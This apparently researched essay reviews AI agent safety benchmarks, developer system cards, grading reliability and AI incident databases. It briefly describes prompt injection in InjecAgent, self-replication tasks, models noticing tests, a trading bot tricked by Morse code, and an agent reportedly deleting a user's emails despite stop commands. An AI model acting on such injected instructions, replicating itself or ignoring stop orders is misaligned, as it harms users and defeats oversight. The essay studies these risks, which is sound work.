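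The missing topics also fit badly with the idea that evaluators avoid unclear rules, since almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't evade its overseers. A multiple-choice chemistry question is easy to mark because it has a clear answer, which isn't the same as a clear rule of conduct. Testing whether an agent would escape from its computer takes a realistic computer, a plausible reason to escape and somebody to watch, even though the rule is clear.

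*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test how agents behave. Six of them focus on autonomy and control. One, RepliBench, has 86 tasks related to self-replication, such as copying a model's weights and obtaining computing power.

In 28 of the 40 benchmarks, a program applies fixed rules to score the result. InjecAgent, for instance, hides malicious instructions in the material that an agent reads, then checks whether the agent used the attacker's tool. A language model does the judging in 7 benchmarks, 4 combine the two methods, and 1 relies on rubrics that people wrote for each task. (Li and colleagues elsewhere call judging by language models the dominant method, which is hard to reconcile with their own count.)

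The agents are mostly tested in artificial settings. 34 benchmarks use a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes have no real consequences, and only one uses live systems. The setting matters because rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher in the more realistic benchmarks than in less realistic ones that test similar risks.

Another 24 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour and ignore whether the agent got its work done. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on them. Measuring only unsafe behaviour is tolerable where the rule is clear, as with a plainly malicious request, because refusing is the right answer. In an unclear situation, refusing may be the mistake, so an evaluator also has to count needless refusals.

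Still, some of the largest gaps in what the surveyed benchmarks cover involve clear rules. None of the 40 benchmarks is mainly about robustness, such as whether an agent behaves equally safely when the same request is worded differently. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for its working notes and has to summarise them. The summary can leave out a clear instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then acts without asking. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which this led to destructive actions.

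### What developers do beyond benchmarks

Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between test results and real-world risk the "evaluation gap". It arises partly because tests take place in artificial settings and partly because some models can tell they are being tested. Both problems can occur even when the rules are clear.

Developers have been trying to narrow it. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long document describing their tests. Cards from September 2026 contain much that a count of benchmarks would miss.

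Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, starts with familiar tests of single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, some clearly harmful and some clearly benign. Anthropic also tested requests with ambiguous contexts and ran long conversations. For the conversations, its policy experts wrote a description of a made-up user, including the user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user.

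Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that posed a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately from start to finish only 60% of the time, with a margin of error of 14 points. In the app, the figures were 100% and 94%. Some drop was likely, because the two kinds of test have different grading rules and one lapse fails an entire conversation. But a developer that tested only single messages would have seen little sign of the problem.

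Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts and described details that a pass-or-fail score leaves out. For example, the model sometimes set a limit and later relaxed it. In a test about political influence campaigns, it helped with legitimate messaging but declined to write a coordinated posting schedule that would have made fake accounts look like independent people.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests built from difficult conversations that took place on OpenAI's products. OpenAI introduced these tests because recent models had scored close to the maximum on its older ones. In some of the conversations, which concern self-harm or violence, no single message reveals what the user intends, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also tests how the model responds to teenagers who are becoming emotionally reliant on it, which is close to the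 contested questions about companion chatbots.

In another test, OpenAI simulated how the model would behave on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. The model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. This test comes closer than most to sampling ordinary work, with its natural mix of clear and unclear requests. But OpenAI's staff presumably write better instructions than most people, and the number of flags doesn't show how many requests were unclear.

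OpenAI also had two outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, evaluate its model's alignment. For Fable 5.1, 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts to get help with cyberattacks. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and it got useful information on two. Most of this red-teaming concerns requests that the developer has already decided to block, so it tests how reliably a rule is enforced more than which rule is right.

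The tests in these cards mostly use simulated users instead of real ones. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns used simulated people as targets, which was one reason the company called the result inconclusive. A test with simulated users can show that a model gives in after ten messages, but not whether using the model makes people lonelier.

This evidence weakens Yu and colleagues' account, at least for the two developers. Both test long conversations and ambiguous intent, and they are adding more such tests. Anthropic introduced a set of multi-turn tests on elections in July. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for November's successor models, covers much the same categories. But the published scores still cover clear cases best. Among its harmful-request tests, Anthropic publishes separate scores for clearly harmful requests, benign requests and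 long conversations, but none for ambiguous single requests.

### Why clear cases attract tests

None of the reviewers asked benchmark makers why they chose their topics, so the evidence about motives is circumstantial, but several pressures seem to favor the same topics.

The most basic influence on what evaluations test is the need for labels that people accept. A request for a violent story may be fine from an adult but not from an eight-year-old, so a test that includes it must specify the reader. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lists the possible harms and benefits of answering a request, then weighs them against each other. The researchers set the weights to reproduce existing labels for 250 harmful and 250 benign requests. With those weights, a benefit counted for only about 7.6% as much as a harm. This suggests that benefits hardly affected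 how people or models had labelled the requests, as one would expect if few of the requests involved a difficult trade-off.

Evaluators who do include a contested case have to take a side. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model refused to give the dose of a drug that somebody wanted to inject, but explained how to make the injection safer. Many doctors and drug charities give such advice because it may help people who will inject anyway avoid infection. Others think it makes drug use easier. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted such answers as failures, even though many of them discouraged drug use.

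This affected the headline score. Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. Someone who believes in harm reduction could read the same transcripts and see a smaller decline, or none.

Clear cases are also cheaper to mark. A program can check instantly whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, and it gives the same verdict every time. Human graders can judge subtler cases but cost more. Language-model graders are a compromise, though Li and colleagues report that the position of the answers makes their verdicts inconsistent about 40% of the time, and that they inflate the scores of wordy answers by around 15%. Simplifying the test environment also saves time. ToolEmu, which has a language model imitate the software that an agent uses, takes about 15 minutes, whereas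 building a real sandbox takes about 8 hours. But when people checked the failures ToolEmu found, 31.2% were false alarms.

Developers and customers like to compare models, and a fixed test with a fixed answer key makes that easy, but the comparisons may not mean much outside the test. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four agent benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. They got 0.10, no better than chance. The benchmarks covered different risks, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on another. Even so, a company could truthfully describe the same model as one of the safest or one of the least safe, depending on which benchmark it picked.

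Laws and company policies push evaluators toward testing against written rules. A company that forbids certain uses of its model can turn each prohibition into a set of test requests, as Anthropic does with its usage policy. Yu and colleagues found that 79 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, outside regulation or social standard. But written rules aren't always clear. The EU's list includes "misalignment with human intent or values", which specifies almost nothing. It includes other items, such as chemical and biological weapons, because one failure could be catastrophic, which is a reason to test for them even if few people have been harmed so far.

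Publishing incentives also influence what researchers test. A benchmark that gives each model one clear number is easy to present in a paper and perhaps on a leaderboard, and companies can quote the number when it goes up. Prandi and colleagues cite research on "safetywashing", which found that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general capability rather than anything its developer did for safety. Yu and colleagues worry that easily readable scores can satisfy researchers and businesses while leaving out what matters most to the people affected.

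This pressure has a limit, because an easy test stops being useful once models almost always pass it. GPT-6 Astra passes 99.99% of OpenAI's tests in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, so those tests can show almost no further improvement. OpenAI has dropped some older tests for this reason. As models improve, evaluators need harder cases to tell them apart, and some of those will be harder because the right response is less obvious.

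### What unreliable labels cost

Clear cases also have a statistical advantage. Suppose model A fails on 10% of test items and model B on 20%, and graders mislabel one item in five, at random and in both directions.

Out of 1,000 answers, model A gives 100 bad ones. The graders catch 80 of these, but they also mark 180 of the 900 good answers as failures. Model A therefore appears to fail 260 times, or 26%. Model B gives 200 bad answers, of which the graders catch 160, and they wrongly fail another 160 of the 800 good ones. It appears to fail 32% of the time. In general:

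apparent failure rate = 0.2 + 0.6 × true failure rate

Model B is twice as likely to fail as model A, but its score looks only slightly worse. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 6, and random variation from one set of items to another has grown. If *a* and *b* are the two failure rates that the evaluator sees, the number of items needed to detect the difference is proportional to

[*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

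This comes to 25 with perfect labels and about 114 with the unreliable ones, so the evaluator needs about 4.6 times as many items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs around 900 items per model instead of 200. If the graders got only one label in twenty wrong, the evaluator would need about 1.5 times as many items as with perfect labels.

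An evaluator who knows that the graders flip one label in five can invert the formula to recover the true rates of 10% and 20%. The estimates will still be as uncertain as before, so the extra items are still needed.

An error rate of one label in five is plausible. When Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark about teenagers' mental health, their automatic grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most of the disagreements arose when the expert inferred a meaning that the message didn't state. Thirty items are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the labels were grades of quality rather than passes and failures. But a grader that often misses unstated meaning will presumably make more mistakes on a teenager's hints than on a request for a bomb recipe.

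Real errors are also harder to deal with than random ones because they can consistently favor one model over another. If a grader spots crude insults but misses manipulation, a model that manipulates people politely will look safer than one that swears at them. Adding thousands more items will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

The calculation also assumes that every item has a correct label. Two graders might disagree about the person injecting drugs because they have different values, and then neither has made an error. Treating the minority view as noise would hide the disagreement. Yu and colleagues make this point about cases where demographic groups consistently rate the same scenario differently.

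### Can anyone specify harm completely?

A more radical explanation for the shortage of tests in unclear situations would be that no one can write down what harm is. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible and offers a mathematical proof.

The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that half of all requests to a chatbot are harmful. Not knowing whether the next one is harmful is like not knowing how a coin will land, which is one bit of uncertainty. Young calls the true classification *O* and its uncertainty *H(O)*. The information in the system's specification is *I*, and *I(O;I)* is how much of the uncertainty the specification removes. Dividing the two gives what Young calls the safety-capability ratio:

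*I(O;I)* / *H(O)*

A specification that classified every request correctly would remove the whole bit and have a ratio of 1. One that was wrong about a tenth of the harmful requests and a tenth of the harmless ones would remove about 0.53 bits. Young's theorem states that the ratio is always below 1:

*I(O;I)* < *H(O)*

In a short proof, Young reasons that the truth about harm lies outside the specification, so it must contain information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, so none can exist.

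The proof goes wrong in the step from "outside" to "contains information that the specification lacks". A photograph is separate from the coin it shows, yet it can show with complete certainty which side is up. Standard information theory establishes only that *I(O;I)* can't be greater than *H(O)*. The two are equal whenever the specification settles every case, and whether it can do so is the question the proof is supposed to answer. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about the land it represents. But a map can correctly show which of two towns is further north without containing everything, and a specification of harm only has to sort cases into harmful and harmless.

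Young also suggests estimating *H(O)* from how much people disagree about what is harmful, but disagreement and *H(O)* are different quantities. If everyone agrees about every request and half of the requests are harmful, disagreement is zero, but *H(O)* is still one bit.

Young also measures the ambiguity of the word "harm", which could mean physical injury, emotional distress, financial loss or other things. Young argues that if people use the word in several senses, no formal system can guarantee that it matches the truth. But an ambiguous word can still have many clear cases, such as the release of nerve gas in a station, which is harmful under any of those meanings.

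The conclusion is much more plausible as a claim about the world than as a theorem. Young gives the example of a system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. It could minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any one person, and knowing exactly how each patient would fare doesn't settle which is right. Doctors have argued about such choices for centuries without producing a complete set of rules. Young responds to the objection that medicine manages without one by arguing that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every field at once. Young also concedes that the proof relies on assumptions others could challenge.

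A proof that every specification is incomplete, even if sound, wouldn't explain why evaluators choose the tests they do. A benchmark with 500 items needs defensible labels only for those items. The rules on weapons and the rules on companionship would also both be incomplete, so incompleteness alone can't explain why evaluators favor one topic over the other.

Differences in how ambiguous harms are could explain which ones evaluations test. Young proposes that researchers find out which kinds of harm are less ambiguous, and guesses that physical harm is easier to specify than psychological harm. The paper has no measurements, but researchers could easily check the idea by asking many people to label the same cases and comparing how often they agree about each kind of harm. If Young is right, evaluators who want reliable labels will write more tests about physical harms such as poisoning than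 about psychological harms such as loneliness, regardless of which hurt more people.

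## Where do recorded AI harms occur?

Young guesses that physical harm is easier to specify than psychological harm, but which of them hurts more people is a separate question. Researchers study it using public collections of AI incidents. The compilers rely mostly on news reports, so the entries show where people noticed harm rather than how much occurred. The collections are still the largest body of evidence on whether harm concentrates where rules are unclear, and much of that evidence counts against that claim.

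### What each collection counts

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors merge reports of the same event into one numbered incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors exclude harms that would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A scam call with a cloned voice passes this test, so deliberate misuse counts.

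Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. The editors can record a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, but they usually don't record one in which a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page was 1828. The total may be a little lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. Incident 1828 happened during a safety evaluation, when AI agents operated by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

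The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes algorithms that few people would call AI. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, which poorly fits gradual harms such as a chatbot relationship that goes wrong over five months. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) puts the repository's size at over 2,000 incidents.

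The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. Software scans the world's news for entries, and AI writes the summaries and the reasons for each label. The total includes hazards as well as incidents, so it is not a count of injuries. A warning alone can count as a hazard. Of nine entries dated 2 December, six were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could drive humanity extinct and a British minister's advice to keep two bank accounts in case of a cyberattack. The three incidents were two copyright disputes and a break-in at an internet provider. Nine entries are too few to estimate the overall share of hazards.

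The AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, explains that a language model reads the database's reports, 1,600 incidents so far, and classifies them by cause, type of harm and severity. The other three collections overlap too, so adding up their totals would count many events twice.

### Fraud and fakes in the MIT tracker

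The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts incidents into seven domains of risk. In a snapshot of about 1,200 incidents, it attributed 35% to malicious actors and 22% to the failures and limitations of AI systems. Among incidents reported in 2025, the malicious share was 57%. Of the 426 malicious incidents in the snapshot, 329 were classed as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, a category that also includes sexual images made to humiliate someone and students cheating with AI.

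An older set of labels, which the AI Incident Database still displays, covers 988 incidents and allows a comparison.

| | Older labels (988 incidents) | Later snapshot (about 1,200) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 29% | 35% |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 26% | 22% |
| Harm caused intentionally | 42% | 51% |
| Harm before deployment | 2% | 2% |

On the tracker's current page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the same two leading domains and again reports that about half of the incidents were intentional and 2% happened before deployment. The 2% figure is unsurprising because a system seldom harms anyone before people use it.

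Much of the change comes from systems that generate images, voices and video. These now account for around half of reported incidents by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count, and deepfake video is the most common purpose. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most frequently cited systems before 2023. Since then, deepfake video has been involved in more incidents than all three combined. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022.

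The tracker contains few of the harms that people disagree about most. Under the older labels, discrimination and toxic content accounted for 219 of the 988 incidents, misinformation for 109, and privacy and security for 76. At most 40 fell into either the domain for social, economic and environmental damage or the one for how people relate to AI, which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot. Booth notes that incidents in the latter domain rose in 2025, when reports of chatbot-induced delusions became more common.

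The intentional incidents in the tracker are mostly fraud and fakery, which suggests that the rules were clear. A high share of intentional harm doesn't show this by itself, because the tracker counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing some goal. For example, a company that trains a model on copyrighted books acts intentionally, but people disagree about whether this is allowed. Harm can also be accidental when the right action is clear, as when a robotaxi drives into a flooded road.

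Counting incidents also treats them as equal. One incident is a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 victims of at least NT$900 million (about $28 million), for which prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people. Another is a student in Texas reportedly posting a fake nude image of one classmate. The tracker rates severity, but people find it hard to agree on such ratings. In the pilot study behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weighting incidents by such ratings would therefore make the results depend partly on who did the rating.

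Editors' own groupings show a more mixed set of harms than the tracker's domains do. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. The groups included 27 scams, 25 cases of political influence, 19 errors in legal and other formal records, 18 accidents with robots and vehicles, 12 cases of sexual imagery, and 11 cases of chatbots involved in violence, self-harm or delusions. Atherton warns against reading these counts as frequencies. Many of the political cases come from Kosovo because Atherton chose to search the local press there.

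### 1,331 incidents involving children

The most detailed evidence on how harm arises concerns children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026 by researchers mainly at the University of Texas at Austin, covers 1,331 incidents in which AI was materially involved and at least one person affected was under 18. The researchers took 1,143 incidents from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, and excluded purely speculative claims.

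After a pilot, two team members independently gave each incident one code for harm to the individual child, one for harm to a wider group, and one for the failure closest to the harm. They then settled their disagreements by discussion. For 150 incidents, the researchers measured agreement between the original codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. It was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failures. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers call every finding about failures provisional.

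| Type of failure | Incidents | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and context | 779 | Violation of contextual norms, 398; breach of regulations or governance rules, 227; overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, 146 |
| Misuse | 297 | Malicious use, 228 |
| Model or technical failure | 196 | Poor robustness or reliability, 128; made-up content, 47 |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | Almost all leaks of private information |

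Only 15% of the incidents were mainly technical failures. The most common harms were to children's dignity and identity (475) and to their mental health (409), followed by loss of freedom or rights (135) and physical harm (85). In 112 cases the reports were too vague to assign a harm to the individual child.

Violation of contextual norms, the largest single failure, is the best evidence here for the claim that harm concentrates where rules are unclear. It occurs when someone deploys a system in a setting where it breaks people's expectations about safety or age. In 2023, for example, Snap added the chatbot My AI to an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Parents disagree about what a chatbot should tell a 13-year-old about sex, and nobody had written a detailed rule for it.

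But a norm can depend on context and still be clear. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), a survey of AI harms by age group, lists chatbots that advised minors on how to conceal alcohol and sexual activity. Hardly any parent would defend that advice. The researchers' code doesn't separate such cases from the disputed ones.

Overreliance and misleadingly human-like design fit the claim better. In one of the 146 cases, a 14-year-old died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot for months. The researchers record that the failure and the death occurred together, but don't claim that one caused the other. Even this case is partly clear, because almost everyone thinks a chatbot should direct a suicidal teenager to help, and the researchers list the lack of any such referral as a contributing failure. But people dispute whether a company should offer teenagers an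 emotionally intimate chatbot at all.

Despite its title, the study didn't test any benchmarks or models. The researchers also didn't record which company made or deployed the system in each incident, so their data can't show whether any of those systems had passed a benchmark. They argue that a model could pass every benchmark and still do severe harm in a school or a companion app. This is reasonable, and their worked examples support it, but they didn't measure how often it happens.

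### People who never used the system

In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photos of their classmates into fake nude images, which spread through messaging groups. The girls in the photos hadn't used the app, so a safeguard meant to protect its users couldn't have helped them.

Reports about generative AI usually describe harm to bystanders. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers coded what harm occurred, who suffered it and how it arose. They could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of contributing failures, so the counts below overlap.

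The largest category of harm was loss of autonomy, with 178 cases. These included 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft and 69 in which people lost control of their work or likeness. In all but one of the autonomy cases, the victims were people or organisations other than the user. Political and economic harm came next with 106 cases, followed by misinformation with 84. Physical harm appeared in only 9 cases.

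Failures in how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents, compared with 118 for failures in development and testing, 112 for design and 9 for release. Malicious use alone contributed to 198, or 40% of all incidents. For example, companies lost money to callers who imitated their executives, and political operatives faked videos of their opponents. Users themselves were more often hurt by the system's mistakes, most commonly made-up information.

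Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly address harm to its users. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot invents a court case, an error that can harm the lawyer who asked, but not how many people will fall for a fake video. Typical benchmarks therefore can't measure much of the recorded harm, for reasons unrelated to how clear the rules are.

Contested rules appear in these data under unexpected names. Li and colleagues use "contested use" for disputes about whether somebody used AI, such as false accusations of cheating, and found only 7 such disputes. Their category "failure to comply with contextual norms" (36) covers systems that produce gibberish or parrot the user, so it isn't comparable with the 398 violations in the study of children.

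The real disagreements are in two other categories. One is the collection and use of training data, which contributed to 86 incidents. Courts are still hearing such disputes. In December 2026 the Dutch company Icecat sued OpenAI for €155 million, alleging that it had copied Icecat's product database to train ChatGPT. The other is undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, with 80 incidents, such as publishers replacing human illustrators. Together these come to at most 166 incidents, or a third of the total, fewer than the 198 with malicious use. The number of contested cases is probably lower, because the second category also includes students who used AI to cheat.

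Some of these counts include harm that may not have happened, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report was inconclusive. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, the coders treated the decision as wrong.

### Clear rules that nobody enforces

Incidents involving sexual images of children fit least well with the idea that harm occurs where rules are unclear, because few rules are clearer than the one against such images. In the study of 1,331 incidents, 316 concerned sexual depictions of minors made or altered with AI, and another 131 concerned sexual exploitation, such as distributing or selling the images. Together they make up about a third of the total.

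The failure codes obscure how clear the rule is in these 447 cases, which involve child sexual abuse material or something close to it. The researchers attributed 138 of them to violations of contextual norms, 100 to malicious use and 78 to breaches of regulations or governance rules. Those 138 cases make up more than a third of the 398 contextual violations, so using the 398 as a count of unclear situations would badly overstate how many there were.

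Even when everyone agrees about the rule, harm may occur because the companies able to prevent it don't do so. From late December 2025, users could use Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photos of real women and children. Booth cites an estimate that it was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it. xAI then restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk and xAI, alleging that the companies had ignored repeated warnings. If that is true, they already knew about the problem and didn't need a better test to find it.

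Harm is also hard to prevent when nobody knows who made the AI tool. More than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Reporters can see which platform carried a scam advertisement, but seldom which model produced it. The tools that Li and colleagues could identify behind fake nude images were built on open models such as Stable Diffusion. People who build tools on open models can remove the safeguards, so the original developer's test results may not apply to the tool people use.

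A moral rule can also be clear before there is a law the police can enforce. During the Grok scandal, the British government was still planning to bring into force a law against creating such images.

Popchanovska and colleagues took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the three collections and had a language model extract every response to the incident. The model found responses in 6,902 articles. The researchers started with an existing list of 23 kinds of measures, drawn from 13 frameworks for managing AI risk, but it had no separate category for many of the responses. They added nine kinds, including court action, restrictions on a product, compensation and denial. These nine made up 37% of the responses in the AI Incident Database and in AIAAIC, and 42% in the OECD monitor. At least three quarters of the classified entries in each collection had one or more of them.

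This is consistent with people enforcing rules only after somebody gets hurt, but the evidence is weak. The totals combine lawsuits with denials, and a lawsuit may be about a contested rule, as Icecat's is. The researchers also used the first article about each incident, so they missed anything that happened later. They recorded only what newspapers reported, and newspapers are more likely to cover court cases than fixes made without publicity.

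Popchanovska and colleagues interpret their findings using safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents happen when a safety constraint is missing or unenforced, or when warnings don't reach the people who could act. If New Mexico's allegations are true, xAI had a clear constraint and didn't enforce it.

Everyone agrees that a pupil shouldn't make a nude image of a classmate. People may disagree about whether the app's maker, the developer of the underlying model, the app store or the school should stop it, and that could be why nobody does. But this disagreement is about who should enforce the rule, and an evaluator doesn't have to resolve it to test whether an image model will undress a stranger in a photo. Hardly anyone thinks the model should comply, so the test would be easy to mark. So if evaluators neglect image apps, unclear rules can't be the reason.

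### Sorting the incidents by kind of rule

The table sorts the main categories by whether the rule was contested, the instruction was underspecified, or the rule was clear but not enforced. It also includes technical failures, which involve none of these problems. The placements are judgements about typical cases, and every category has exceptions.

| Category | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
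| Scams and impersonation | Clear but unenforced | Almost everyone condemns fraud |
| Sexual images and exploitation of children | Clear but unenforced | Almost everyone condemns it, and many tools still allow it |
| Breaches of regulations | Mostly clear but unenforced | A rule existed, and somebody broke it |
| Use of training data without permission | Contested | Developers, artists and publishers disagree |
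| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Mostly contested | People agree about crises but not about affection |
| Technical failures, such as a robotaxi entering a flooded road | Clear | The system couldn't do what everyone wanted |
| Violations of contextual norms, apart from sexual cases | Cannot be sorted | The label covers both disputed and obvious norms |
| Political influence | Cannot be sorted | It ranges from covert propaganda to crude jokes about politicians |
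| Incidents with AI agents | Cannot be sorted | The label combines attacks, disobedience and vague requests |

The data on children allow a rough calculation. Start with the 447 sexual cases, then add the malicious uses and breaches of regulations that did not involve sexual harm:

447 + (228 − 100) + (227 − 78) = 724

This is 54% of all 1,331 incidents. The best candidates for unclear rules are the other violations of contextual norms and the cases of overreliance:

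(398 − 138) + 146 = 406

Even if all of these were unclear, unclear cases would make up only 31% of incidents. Most of the rest are technical failures, privacy leaks and improper uses.

The result depends on how the cases were coded. The two coders had particular trouble telling violations of contextual norms from breaches of governance rules (roughly, unwritten expectations from written rules). If all 149 governance breaches outside the sexual cases should have been coded as unclear, the clear cases would fall to 575 and the unclear ones would rise to 555. The coding of the 447 sexual cases is less open to doubt, because it depends on what happened to the child rather than on a judgement about which failure most directly led to the harm.

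Severity could also change the ranking. On the original figures, the unclear cases would have to be about 1.8 times as severe on average to equal the clear ones in total harm. They could plausibly be that severe if they include suicides, but this isn't obvious, because the clear cases include the sexual abuse of children. Slow harm such as dependence is also less likely to reach the news, which would make the unclear cases look rarer than they are.

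These figures bear only on the total amount of harm, since incident counts alone can't show harm per exposure.

Harm from underspecified instructions is hard to find in these data because neither the MIT tracker's domains nor the failure codes in the two studies include a category for it. Atherton's group of 11 incidents with agents and cyberattacks might contain some cases, but it also contains ransomware and a theft in which someone used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot hand over $200,000 in tokens. In another incident, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop, which were clear even if her original request was not. To find out how often vague requests lead to harm, coders would need to know what the user first asked for, and news reports often leave that out.

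## How far can AI incident databases be trusted?

Recorded incidents involve breaches of clear rules more often than unclear situations. But a record exists only if somebody noticed the harm, blamed an AI system and told someone else. Researchers have compared the databases with better data in only a few cases, and the two matched poorly. The true share of incidents that broke clear rules could therefore differ from the recorded share.

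### Three quantities in one count

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use a system, how often that use does harm, and how likely it is that a harmful event ends up in the records:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded

The number of incidents added to a database each year can rise faster than harm does, even while the AI system becomes safer. Suppose a chatbot holds 1 million conversations in a year and 100 of them harm someone. Journalists and volunteers document 5% of these cases, so the database gains 5 incidents. The next year, the developer halves the rate of harm to 50 per million conversations, but the chatbot holds 4 million conversations, so 200 of them harm someone. The press is also more interested, and 10% of the cases are documented. The database therefore gains 20 incidents, four times as many as the year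 before, although harm has only doubled.

Something similar seems to have happened with self-driving cars. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the researchers estimate that the cars' mileage rose faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

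The mileage for 2025 is rough. The researchers scaled up the mileage published by Waymo, the largest operator, using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the 68% estimate gives a lower industry mileage and about 7.5 crashes per million miles, still a lower rate than in 2024.

Few other AI companies have to report harm, and where reporting isn't required, incident counts depend more on how likely an event is to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles between an event and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If 90% of cases get past each hurdle, 53% reach the database. If 70% do, only 12% reach it. A kind of harm that is somewhat less likely to get past each hurdle can therefore look more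 than four times rarer than another that is equally common.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues used these reports to check the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). One of them founded the database, so they had no obvious reason to want a bad result.

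The database gained 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. News reports often appear late, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and even that was not statistically significant.

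They then borrowed an idea from epidemic control. Health agencies with incomplete data often decide which phase an outbreak is in, such as rapid expansion or decline, instead of estimating the exact number of cases. Abraham and colleagues defined six such phases for AI incidents and used the number of incidents and its recent trend to assign each month to a phase. The database and the DMV reports gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

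(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

AI incident databases are barely better than guessing as a guide to whether incidents are rising or falling. In October 2023, for example, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them reportedly hit a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet. Cruise's collision reports to the DMV fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the incident database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which researchers attribute to a surge in coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but the database didn't show the fall in Cruise's collision reports.

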